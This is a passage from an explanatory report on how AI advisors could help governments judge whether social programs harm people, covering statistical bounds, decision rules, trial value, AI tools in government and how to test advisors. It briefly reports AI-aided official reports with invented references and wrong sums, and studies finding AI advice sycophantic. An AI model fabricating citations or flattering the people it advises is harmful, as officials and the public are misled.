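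Researchers can narrow the range if they know something about the participants. Suppose half of the jobseekers are under 40, and training raises their employment from 60% to 90% but lowers employment among the older half from 60% to 40%. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%. But the program must have harmed between 20% and 60% of the older group and between 0% and 10% of the younger group. Averaging the two groups gives a range of 10% to 35% for all jobseekers.

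Kallus applied this method to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with added counseling from a public or a private provider. Slightly more people found work within six months with public counseling than with private. Without information about the jobseekers, the analysis could not rule out that a switch from private to public counseling would harm nobody. When it included their recorded characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, which means that the switch would leave some people without work who would otherwise have found it.

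In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) traces the basic idea to the logician George Boole in 1854 and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1951. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues (2013), as well as Kallus, with the version that uses personal characteristics.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. It may be reasonable to assume that people who would do well without training also tend to do well with it. If so, the fraction harmed can't exceed p0 × (1 − p1), which is 21% in the example. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm* that researchers cannot test such assumptions, because they concern two outcomes that nobody observes in the same person.

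Another approach is to combine several experiments, as *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) does. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, describe an assumption that makes this possible. The assumption is that, among people who would have had the same outcome without the program, the chance of success with it is the same in every study. This is hard to believe of social programs because different organizations deliver them in different ways.

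An advisor should report both the lower and upper limits on the share of people harmed, and should treat neither as an estimate. The upper limit often reflects how little anyone can know. If half of the people would succeed anyway, a program that does nothing would have a range of 0 to 50%, so "up to 35% harmed" is less alarming than it sounds. A lower limit above zero is more useful because it shows that the program harms some people. For outcomes with many possible values, such as test scores, Sawant and Stensrud expect the range to be uninformative in most cases.

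### Finding the people at risk

Officials who know that a program harms 10% of people can do little to protect them without knowing who those people are. A causal forest is a machine-learning method for estimating how an effect varies with people's traits. It builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the trial's data. Each tree divides people by traits such as age or past earnings, using splits chosen to separate large effects from small ones. It then estimates the effect in each group from people whose data were not used to choose the splits. Averaging over all the trees gives an estimated effect for any combination of traits.

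The estimate is still an average for people with the same traits. Even if a forest predicts that training helps 30-year-olds with little schooling, some of them may be worse off for it. In the job-training example, up to 10% of the younger group could be worse off even though the group gains a lot overall.

Chance alone can also make some groups appear to lose. Suppose a program raises everyone's outcome by 0.05 SD and researchers divide 2,000 participants into 20 groups of 100. The estimated effect in each group has a standard error of 0.20 SD, so about eight groups will appear to lose, and the worst will typically show a loss of about 0.32 SD.

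An advisor can correct for this by moving each group's estimate toward the overall average. If true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.06 SD, the group's own result should get only about 8% of the weight. The apparent loss of 0.32 SD then becomes an estimated gain of about 0.02 SD. The group's result still raises the chance that the program harms it from 20% to 37%. That is a good reason to study the group further, but not to exclude it.

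The same noise can make the lower limit on the fraction harmed too high. If a program raises employment from 60% to 65% in each of 20 groups, the true lower limit is zero, but applying the formula directly to the noisy results would give about 2%. Kallus avoids this by using one part of the data to find which groups lose and another to measure their losses. When his method picks the wrong groups in a randomized trial, the range tends to be too wide rather than too narrow.

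Officials can ask for a similar check on any claim about a subgroup. Researchers fit the forest to half of the participants, then use it to pick out the people in the other half with the worst predicted effects. If, among these people, those in the program do worse than those in the control group, the predicted harm is less likely to be due to chance. The check needs a large trial, because detecting a difference in effect between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

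When an advisor reports evidence that a program harms a particular group, it should say whether the researchers named that group in advance, how many groups they examined, and whether the result held up in people they had left out of the first analysis. If there are no trial data, the advisor's suggestion that older jobseekers, for example, might end up worse off is a guess about what to measure, however detailed the explanation.

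### Carrying a result to a new place

When a program affects groups differently, it is risky to apply a trial's average effect elsewhere. The job-training trial had equal numbers of younger and older people. If only 20% of jobseekers in another city are under 40, and training has the same effect on each age group there, it will lower employment by 10 percentage points (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10), even though it raised employment overall in the trial.

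This calculation is called reweighting, and Kallus recommends it when recorded characteristics explain how the trial's participants differ from the people an official wants to serve. It gives the right answer only if those characteristics cover every difference between the two groups that changes the program's effect. If the older jobseekers in the trial lost out because local factories had closed, their age is a poor predictor of the effect in a city with a growing economy.

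Reweighting also assumes that the program and the alternative stay the same. Adjusting Tennessee's pre-K results for family income, for example, would not show the program's effect in a place where fewer children would otherwise stay at home. Expanding a program may also change its effect, by bringing in less experienced staff or by training more people to compete for the same jobs.

Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for applying a result to a new setting on assumptions nobody can defend. He proposes starting with weak assumptions and showing how much each stronger one narrows the range of possible effects. Suppose a trial found that a program raised employment by 5 percentage points among the kinds of people who make up 80% of a city's jobseekers, but included nobody like the other 20%. If 60% of this untested group would find work without the program, its effect on them could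 be anything from −60 to +40 points. The effect for all the city's jobseekers then lies between −8 and +12 points.

If an official assumes that the effect on the missing group lies between −20 and +30 points, the range narrows to between 0 and +10. That assumption alone changes the conclusion from "might do harm" to "does no harm on average". Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". An advisor should show officials which assumption rules out average harm, so that they can judge whether it is plausible from what they know of the city.

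The advisor may also be less accurate about mentoring or early education than it was in Vivalt's test, so intervals that were about right there may be too narrow for these programs. Liu and colleagues give an example from medicine. When outside researchers tested a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition, it missed 67% of the patients who had it and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

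### Choosing a decision rule

After the advisor has stated the risk, officials have to decide how much of it to accept. For the math program, the true effect has a 95% chance of lying between about −0.05 and 0.15 SD. If officials treat those limits as firm and ignore the program's cost for the moment, common decision rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | What it considers | Choice for the math program |
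|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The average over all possible effects | Offer it to everyone |
| Maximin | The worst possible effect | Reject it |
| Minimax regret | The largest possible loss from choosing wrongly | Offer it to 75% of children |
| Double weight on average losses | The average, with losses counted twice | Offer it to everyone |

Expected value uses the whole forecast, so it is only as reliable as the forecast's probabilities. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it would block almost any new program, because officials can rarely rule out a small loss. Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one officials could have made had they known the true effect. Offering the program to everyone risks a regret of 0.05 SD per child, and offering it to nobody risks 0.15 SD. If 75% of children receive it, the regret is at most 0.0375 SD, whether the program helps or harms.

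Manski favors minimax regret when officials have no credible probabilities, and he prefers it to the usual test of statistical significance. That test normally limits the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5% but allows a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real one, regardless of how much damage each error would do. An advisor that reports "no significant evidence of harm" can therefore mislead officials, especially after a small trial.

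Perhaps harming one person should count for more than helping another. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) starts from the medical principle "do no harm". A doctor may consider it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. People may feel the same about a government that causes someone to lose a job. Giving harm more weight also has a practical appeal in social policy, because people who are harmed by a program may stop trusting the agency that offered it.

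Such a rule depends on the fraction harmed, which a trial can't measure exactly. Suppose officials give each job lost twice the weight of a job gained. The training program adds 5 jobs per 100 people overall, so they should approve it only if it harms fewer than 5 in 100. If the fraction harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 35%, they can't tell whether it meets that test. The results by age raise the lower limit to 10%, so they should not offer the program to everyone. They could still offer it to people under 40, who gain much more than they could lose. The expected-value rule would also restrict training to people under 40, so the extra weight on job losses changes the decision here only if officials have to treat both age groups alike.

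Giving extra weight to harm also favors whatever policy is already in place. With double weight on harm, officials would refuse to start the training program for everyone. On the same evidence, they would refuse to end it if it already existed, because ending it would deprive at least 15 people in every 100 of a job.

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different objection, using a made-up example with three options for tuberculosis patients. Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep a dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the others with an infection that resists strong drugs. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with an infection that resists weak drugs. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared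 with strong ones. Yet compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients.

A doctor who only counted people helped and harmed could therefore switch treatments twice, each time for an apparently sensible reason, and end up with a treatment that harms most patients. This can happen because the count gives avoiding a side effect the same weight as avoiding death. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to assign a value to each outcome and compare averages, which always gives a consistent ranking. The ranking still depends on a value judgment, since different values can put the three treatments in any order.

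Officials have better reason to give harm extra weight when it is severe and permanent, and when they cannot separate the people who would lose from those who would gain. The choice of weight is theirs, but the advisor can show the result with equal weights and how much extra weight would change it. Officials should reject the math program only if they count losses in the average score more than 13 times as much as gains. This figure does not cover losses to individual children, which could occur even if the average rises.

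### When a trial should come first

If officials could learn the math program's true effect before deciding, they would avoid it in the 16% of cases where it does harm. The average loss in those cases is 0.026 SD, so perfect information is worth 0.16 × 0.026, or about 0.004 SD per participant. No trial can be worth more than this to officials who only need to know whether the average effect is above zero.

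A real trial is worth less because its result is uncertain. With 800 children in each group, the decision should change only if the measured loss is greater than about 0.05 SD, since a smaller loss would not outweigh the favorable forecast. The chance of measuring a loss that large is about 7%, and the trial is worth about 0.0012 SD for each later participant.

The loss from delay can easily exceed that. If the program would serve 10,000 children a year, postponing it for a year gives up an expected gain of 0.05 SD for each of them. Even perfect information would make up for this loss only after 125,000 more children had taken part. A trial that holds back only the 800 children in its control group, while the other 800 start at once, gives up much less. It would make up for the lost gains after about 35,000 more children had taken part, not counting its administrative costs. If the program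 has too few places anyway, a lottery doesn't reduce anyone's overall chance of getting in.

These figures often understate the case for a trial because they leave out the program's cost. Suppose officials consider the math program worth its price only if it raises scores by at least 0.04 SD. The forecast of 0.05 SD is then close to the threshold, so perfect information is worth about 0.015 SD per participant, nearly four times its value when cost is ignored.

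A trial can also show whom to serve. Offering job training to everyone adds 5 jobs per 100 jobseekers, while offering it only to those under 40 adds 15. Learning about the age difference is therefore worth 10 jobs per 100 jobseekers, even though the average effect was already favorable. An official who looked only at the average would see little reason to run a trial and would miss most of its benefit.

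A one-year forecast also leaves out losses that emerge later, as they did in Tennessee. The calculation assumes the forecast's probabilities are correct, so if the advisor is overconfident, its figures will understate the value of checking it.

### A specimen recommendation

Suppose 1,600 children have applied to the math program and the state has 800 places in the first year. No trial has tested the program, and without it 60% of such children pass the state math test. An advisor's recommendation could read:

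> I recommend filling the 800 places by lottery this year and waiting for the results before expanding the program. Nobody has run a randomized trial of this program, so this advice is based on a forecast. My best estimate is that after one year the program would move a typical child from the 50th percentile in math to the 52nd, and about 62 children in 100 would pass the state test, compared with 60 without it. There is an 80% chance that the lottery will show a result between the 48th and 56th percentiles. There is about a 16% chance that the program lowers scores on average, though most such losses would be very small, and about a 2% chance of a loss of more than two percentile points. Some children may do worse even if the average rises. Anywhere from 0 to 38 in every 100 would pass without the program but fail with it, and the lottery can't show the exact number. No data show which children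 are most at risk. Those who already get good help with homework might lose by attending, so I suggest asking families about this before the lottery and comparing the results for these children separately. I assume that the staff and hours will match the plan, and that the program will work here as similar ones have worked elsewhere. The forecast does not cover behavior, or test scores after the first year. I have mostly been tested on other kinds of programs, so the true uncertainty may be greater. If the state counts gains and losses equally and considers a gain of this size worth the cost, the program is worth running on this forecast, and counting average losses twice as heavily does not change this. The lottery has little downside, because half of the applicants would miss out this year anyway. I recommend against expanding the program if the children who won a place score more than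 two percentile points below the others. If it does expand, I suggest comparing the two groups again after three years, because some harms appear late.

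## What is known about AI advice inside governments

As of late 2026, officials mainly use AI to find documents, summarize them and draft text. Documented cases of AI recommending a program, as in the specimen advice on the math program, are much harder to find. Officials who use these tools say the tools save time, but evaluators have rarely checked whether the tools describe programs' effects accurately.

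### What officials use AI for

More than 20,000 UK civil servants used generative AI for three months on tasks such as drafting documents and summarizing meetings. AI could save each of them nearly two weeks a year, according to the government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. In a separate trial, 3,549 office staff at the Department for Work and Pensions used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for six months. Arzilli, Lynch and Page, in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, estimated that it saved them an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. According to Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, searching for information and writing emails were among the tasks with the greatest savings, and 73% of users reported better work. But they were judging their own work, so this doesn't show that their briefings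 became more accurate.

Other tools search or sort particular collections of documents. *Building better government*, a UK government web page, describes Parlex, which searches the records of Parliament and has over 700 active users, and Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. The government receives about 23 million such responses a year, and analyzing them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days. It has tried Consult on 26 live consultations and reports that the tool "consistently matched human performance" at this sorting. But sorting opinions accurately doesn't show whether a program works. A consultation on Scared Straight might have drawn hundreds of sincere letters of support, and officials could not have learned from them, however well sorted, how the program affected reoffending.

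A tool called Scout comes closer to giving warnings. It searches the documents of major government projects, such as railways and IT systems, for possible risks, which expert reviewers then judge. Scout is still being tested, and it covers whether projects deliver what they promised, not whether a social program harms its participants.

The closest documented case to AI recommending policy comes from California. After the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, the state collected more than 1,300 comments from residents, and AI helped turn them into 19 policy options, according to The GovLab. The options came from the comments, and the exercise did not forecast their effects. Officials may also ask chatbots for advice privately. *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a blog post from the Government Analysis Function, mentions a news story about a UK minister who had used AI for policy advice, and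 its author suspects that senior leaders around the world are experimenting. Nobody evaluates conversations like these, so the published record probably understates how often AI recommends policy.

### Policy Atlas

Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, built a tool for finding evidence called Policy Atlas. An official describes a policy problem, and the tool searches a database of more than 400 million academic works and another of more than 20 million policy documents. It then screens the results for relevance, extracts the programs, outcomes and effect sizes, rates the strength of the evidence and writes a summary with citations. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* traces the idea to a comparison of more than 30 obesity policies that took specialists two years. Nesta wants any policy team to be able to produce something similar in a fraction of that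 time.

By September 2026, roughly 100 people in UK government departments had tried the tool, and it had run more than 1,000 searches. Forty of these users at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office had it for several weeks and used it on real policy questions. The team gathered evidence from usage data, comments in Microsoft Teams and short interviews with people who had completed real tasks (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026, *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*). People who gave up on the tool would be less likely to appear in such interviews.

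The most informative comment came from a research officer at the health department, who said that Policy Atlas had saved a great deal of time in finding out what other countries do, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. That is reassuring if officials still weigh the evidence themselves, but some may not have time. In earlier interviews by Nesta, a former special adviser to the prime minister imagined using the tool to gather the key evidence two hours before a meeting.

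The developers have tested one part of the tool, how it rates the strength of evidence. At first a language model gave each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell how the model had reached them. Now a model reads the title and abstract and assigns the document to a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion. The category determines a basic score, and fixed rules adjust it, for example by lowering it for a small sample. In *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, Policy Atlas reports a test on 90 documents that people had already labeled. The team chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate model tested, but gave no accuracy figure. With only 90 documents, even an accuracy of 90% would have had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

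This test shows whether the tool recognizes a type of study, not whether it reports the study's result correctly. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* says the developers still needed to evaluate whether the tool finds the most relevant documents, extracts information accurately and reaches the same conclusions as experts. Nesta also said it was repeating some of its own systematic reviews with the tool, including work on parenting programs, and would share the comparison. Nesta does not appear to have published the results, so there is no public evidence on how accurate Policy Atlas is about the effects of programs.

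The scoring rules could mislead officials about harmful programs. Randomized trials and quasi-experimental studies (careful comparisons without random assignment) get the same basic score, so the Tennessee pre-K trial and the weaker but more favorable study from Georgia might look equally strong. When the tool rates a group of similar programs, it starts from the highest-scoring type of evidence in the group. Prison visits for teenagers would start near the top because Cochrane has reviewed them, though the small trials might lower the final score. A high score would accurately rate the strength of the evidence, but the evidence shows harm, so an official who took the score as a sign of a good program would be mistaken.

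A careful user could avoid this mistake by reading the extracted outcomes. But an early version of Policy Atlas also rated predicted impact on a scale from 1 (speculative claims) to 5 (strong causal evidence), which had no obvious place for a program that makes things worse. Nesta's plans are more promising, and include comparing each option with doing nothing and mapping how a program could fail.

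Tests of other AI systems give officials reason to check what such tools report. Princeton University's *SciConBench* has AI agents search the web and answer more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, without access to the reviews' answers. It compares each factual statement in the agents' answers with the experts' conclusions. The researchers conclude from the low scores that reliable synthesis "remains difficult". Policy Atlas has an easier task when a good review exists, because it can use the review. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) gave models extra training to assess policy evaluations. Six of the resulting models improved, but those for attribution (whether the policy caused the change) and for outcomes and impact got worse. An official would need these judgments most to spot harm.

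Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, propose extending their test to claims that draw on several documents, which would show whether a model notices conflicts between sources. The NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) is cautious about Elicit, a similar commercial tool. Studies have found it useful for exploring a topic and as a second reviewer, but it isn't clear whether it can fully replace a review led by people. A tool that finds the right study may still overstate how widely its result applies, as summaries of medical research often did.

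### Four ways of reading the same documents

Officials also use AI to work out what a large set of documents is about, and the method they choose affects the answer. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge tried four methods of thematic analysis on 63 United Nations texts about AI. In thematic analysis, an analyst labels meaningful passages with "codes" and groups the codes into themes.

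Five experts analyzed the texts by hand and noticed unstated relationships and assumptions that the AI models missed. A statistical program grouped words that tend to occur together into 14 rough topics. It required few resources but provided no quotations that anyone could check. A custom version of GPT-4, following a written protocol in a chat window, produced 713 codes with a quotation for each, and the researchers built 12 themes from them. A script sent each document to a GPT model, which returned 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes. The researchers reduced those themes to nine.

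All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing one method over another. The choice depends on how an agency values speed, cost, depth and control, and on whether it may send documents to an outside company. Even the automatic method needed human judgment, because the people who wrote the rules for merging 57 themes into nine decided which themes would exist. Turobov and Coyle recommend the chat-window method as the default, with analysts doing the interpretation. They also recommend that every product made with a model have a written protocol, and that the department's accountable officer approve the method.

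Their main finding makes sense for themes, because nobody has a correct list of themes to compare with. It doesn't apply to claims about effects. If two methods give different answers about what the Tennessee trial found in sixth-grade math, at least one is wrong, and an official can check by reading the trial's paper. Accuracy is a technical criterion for that kind of question, but it doesn't settle who should be accountable for the advice.

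### Invented references in official reports

The best-known failures of AI in government work are citations of studies that do not exist. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte in October 2026 for an AI-aided university report with fake references and wrong sums. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects five cases that have embarrassed governments.

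In 2025, Australia's communications minister published a report on technology for checking people's ages online, in support of the country's ban on social media for children under 16. The Guardian found six faulty references in it, some with identifiers that led to nonexistent articles or to different ones, according to the Czech news site Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). The British organization behind the report admitted using ChatGPT to rewrite some paragraphs but denied using it for the references. Most of the report describes the organization's own tests of existing technology, while the faulty references were in a chapter on new methods. Parliament had already approved the ban in November 2024, so the references can't have influenced that vote.

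These citation errors show little about how well a model judges effects. A model can invent a reference for a true claim, or cite a real trial and get its result backwards. The wrong sums in Western Australia are potentially more serious, because a wrong sum can change a conclusion.

Citation errors are also the easiest to expose, since anyone can search for a study and find that it doesn't exist. A mistaken judgment that a mentoring program will help looks reasonable until someone runs a trial. We therefore can't infer from the number of scandals how often AI misjudges programs. Searching a database of real documents, as Policy Atlas does, should make invented references rarer, but it will not stop a model from misreading a real study.

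### How people respond to AI advice

The caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions, and the forecasters stayed too optimistic about the phone messages in Pakistan despite a disappointing pilot. Neither group was using a chatbot, but both cases suggest that officials may give too little weight to unwelcome or unfamiliar advice. That would limit the value of an advisor that correctly warned of harm.

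More direct evidence may come from Harvard's People Lab, which is building PolicyBot, a chatbot that summarizes research and coaches officials in judging its strength and relevance. The lab's *How can we leverage LLM chatbots to support policymakers* announced studies with policymakers for summer and fall 2026 to test whether the chatbot changes how much officials trust evidence or ask for it. The project page doesn't yet report results.

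The other experiments provide only indirect evidence, because they weren't designed around officials making policy. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI advisor, talking to another person or getting no advice. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and more inclined to flatter them, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. If officials behave similarly, surveys of how much they trust a tool would not show whether it affects their decisions.

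In other settings, AI did change people's minds. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 decisions. The advice was more agreeable than critical on every decision, yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 SD. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, AI summaries above search results affected attitudes to disputed health issues and support for related policies. Agreement is useful only if people converge on the right answer. If several departments consult the same model about the same program, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

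The evidence on overconfidence is mixed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no overall difference in self-confidence between people shown AI advice and people who weren't. But people who relied more on the advice gained more confidence, both in themselves and in the AI. They chose how much to rely on it, so the advice may not have caused the gain. The added confidence also isn't overconfidence if the advice improved their answers.

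*The LLM Effect* (2024) tested a task closer to what an official does with an evidence tool. Expert annotators sorted documents by topic, and a model's suggestions helped them work faster but also biased them toward those suggestions. A policy team that starts from an AI-generated list of options could be slow to think of options the model left out, even though Nesta hopes Policy Atlas will broaden the range officials consider.

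These experiments don't show how officials respond to uncertainty. An official who read the specimen recommendation might weigh the two chances of harm it states sensibly, focus only on the larger one, or ignore both, so developers of an AI advisor can't assume that stating the risk clearly is enough.

### The arguments about access and accountability

Supporters point out that governments often make bad decisions without AI. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls seeing four men from the same school write policies overnight in a room in Downing Street. Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to private companies and paid the companies partly by results. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the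 number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22%, which outweighed the fall. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

Nesta adds that a rapid review of the evidence can take a week and a full review can take months, while policy deadlines rarely allow for either. When the alternative is no search at all, an imperfect search that takes minutes could be a real improvement. But in Gilbert's example, the ministry already had a warning, because probation staff objected to the reform. Faster searches would help officials who want to know about a risk more than officials who have already made up their minds.

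Critics worry about who is accountable for decisions that AI has shaped. Brown (2026), in *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government*, argues that AI is worsening transparency and accountability problems in the US government. Some supporters of using AI partly share this concern. Van de Laar, in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, thinks policymakers could use forecasts to base policy on evidence rather than intuition, but stresses that they, unlike AI, can be held accountable. Staff at Nesta concede that AI "hasn't yet demonstrated transformative power" in policymaking. They warn that poor data could speed up wrong decisions, and that technology companies could gain power without being answerable to citizens. They cite the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people who ran British post offices were wrongly prosecuted because of faulty software.

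Responsibility becomes unclear when an official can blame the tool and its developer can reply that a person made the decision. How serious this is depends on how officials use AI. An evidence table with citations leaves a record that a minister, a journalist or a court can check, which may make a decision easier to question than one made overnight by a small group. A private chatbot conversation leaves outsiders nothing to check. The critics' case is therefore stronger against informal advice than against tools like Policy Atlas, provided someone checks the citations.

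### From advice to policy outcomes

The studies and pilots described here measured time saved, users' opinions, agreement with human analysts, or choices in an experiment. None traced AI advice to the outcomes of the policy officials adopted, so they can't show whether AI has led any government to start or avoid a harmful program.

Tracing AI advice to outcomes requires knowing what officials would have decided without it and what effect each decision would have had. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends recording how work is done before AI changes it, which helps establish what officials would have decided. Even simpler evidence has been hard to get. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) lists difficulty showing value early on as a common obstacle for AI projects in the UK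 government.

Outcomes also take time to appear. Gilbert notes that data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and the losses in Tennessee showed up in third grade, about four years after the children started pre-K. The departmental pilots of Policy Atlas began in late 2025, so any harm from even a policy adopted in their first week would have had only about a year to appear.

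## How to test an advisor before its advice is used

An agency that wants to rely on an AI policy advisor has to test both the advisor and, separately, its most important recommendations. Testing the advisor on many programs shows how often its warnings and reassurances are right, but not whether it is right about a particular after-school program. Checking that requires a trial of the program, which shows almost nothing about the advisor's next recommendation.

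### Measuring how well an advisor detects harm

Suppose 5% of programs do harm, within the earlier estimate of 3% to 10%. An advisor that always answers "it helps or does nothing" is right for 95% of programs but never warns of a harmful one. Models sometimes do give the same answer in every case. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, when asked which of about 1,000 people arrested on drug charges would reoffend, predicted that none of them would.

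A more useful advisor can score lower than a less useful one. The table shows a hypothetical test on 2,000 programs, in which the advisor flags 45% of the harmful programs and 10% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Cleared | 55 | 1,710 | 1,765 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

This advisor judges 88% of the programs correctly, 7 percentage points less than the one that never warns. Its warnings are informative, since 19% of the flagged programs are harmful (45 of 235) compared with 5% of all programs, but most are false alarms. Its reassurances are less informative, because 3% of the cleared programs are still harmful (55 of 1,765).

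An official who rejected all 235 flagged programs would avoid 45 harmful ones but lose 190 others, many of them useful. It would be better to treat a flag as a reason to run a trial. Trials of the flagged programs would cover 45 harmful ones, compared with about 12 in trials of 235 programs chosen at random.

To make this calculation, the agency needs to know a real advisor's catch rate, the share of harmful programs it flags. If a test includes n harmful programs, the margin of error for a catch rate of 45% is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / n). Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points takes about 95 harmful programs, or about 1,900 trials if 5% of programs do harm. At that rate, Vivalt's 36 papers would include about two harmful programs.

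A smaller test can still show whether an advisor detects harm at all. An advisor that flags 10% of programs at random has only a 4% chance of flagging five or more out of 20 harmful ones, while the advisor in the table has a 98% chance. About 400 trials should include 20 harmful programs, but the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of 22 points.

These calculations assume that trials label programs correctly, but trials can be wrong. Suppose a quarter of the programs they label harmful are not harmful, as the earlier estimate suggested for barely significant losses in education. An advisor that flags 45% of truly harmful programs and 10% of the others would then appear to catch only about 36% of harmful programs (0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 10).

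### Getting more from fewer trials

An agency can test an advisor with fewer trials if it deliberately includes more that found harm. A test with 100 harmful programs and 100 others would measure the catch rate well. But 82% of the programs flagged in such a test would be harmful, which would make the warnings look far too reliable, so the agency would have to recalculate that share for the real base rate. A more serious problem is that the agency can select trials this way only if their results are already known, and the model may have memorized them.

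The agency could instead test the advisor only on types of program with a record of harm, chosen before the new results exist. If those programs were as risky as boot camps, where about 16% of studies found harm, the agency would need about 600 trials rather than 1,900. But the results might not apply to other types of program, such as tutoring.

A test could also count every outcome that a trial measures, but this adds limited information because an advisor's errors about one program tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, ten outcomes provide about as much information as two independent ones. Counting more outcomes also produces more false findings of harm, and some outcomes matter little to the people in the program.

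The advisor could also state a probability of harm for each program instead of flagging or clearing it. A flag doesn't distinguish a 12% risk from a 60% risk. Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better. An advisor that gave every program a 5% chance of harm would score 0.0475. If the advisor in the table gave 19% to the programs it flagged and 3% to the rest, it would score 0.0448, an improvement of only 6%. Probabilities are worth collecting, but because so few programs are harmful, the agency would still need a large test to tell whether a better score was due to luck.

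### When a forecast of no effect would also pass

Researchers sometimes count a simulation as successful if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between its effect and the human trial's effect falls within a chosen margin, such as ±0.20 SD. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that the zero reference, a forecast of no effect, often passes the same test. It passes whenever |b| + 1.645 × SE is smaller than the margin, where b is the effect in the human trial and SE is its standard error. Anyone can calculate this sum from the trial alone, before running a model.

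In the Tennessee trial, the estimated effect of a pre-K offer on third-grade reading was −0.062 SD, with a standard error of about 0.043. A forecast of no effect needs a margin above 0.062 + 1.645 × 0.043, or 0.133 SD, to pass the test, so it would pass with a margin of 0.20 SD. A model that confidently predicted a gain of 0.05 SD would be off by 0.112 SD. Adding 0.071 for the uncertainty in the trial gives 0.183, so this model would also pass, even though it had the direction wrong. For sixth-grade math, where the loss was 0.178 SD, a forecast of no effect would need a margin of about 0.25 SD, and both forecasts would fail at 0.20.

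Shao and colleagues applied their check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments described earlier, using the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had set out to test and a margin of ±0.20 SD. GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons and a forecast of no effect passed on 72, so the totals did not show that GPT-4 was responding to the treatments. The better evidence is the 16 comparisons where GPT-4 passed and the forecast of no effect failed. Equally noisy predictions that ignored the treatments would have passed on only about 1.58 comparisons where the forecast of no effect failed, so GPT-4 was responding to the treatments.

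Shao and colleagues also found that shrinking GPT-4's exaggerated effect estimates made them much more useful. Their mean squared error went from 10% below that of the zero reference to 66% below it. Shao and colleagues did this reanalysis after the results were known and chose the margin themselves, so the exact counts matter less than the general problem.

Passing a test that the zero reference fails is not always strong evidence either. Suppose a trial finds an effect of 0.118 SD with a standard error of 0.05, which puts the threshold just above 0.20 SD. A precise simulation whose output did not depend on the treatment would have a 43% chance of passing where the zero reference failed. An agency can calculate this chance in advance and choose a stricter margin if it is too high. But changing the margin does not make up for an imprecise trial. With a margin of ±0.10 SD, a trial needs about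 540 people in each group before even a perfect independent prediction can pass.

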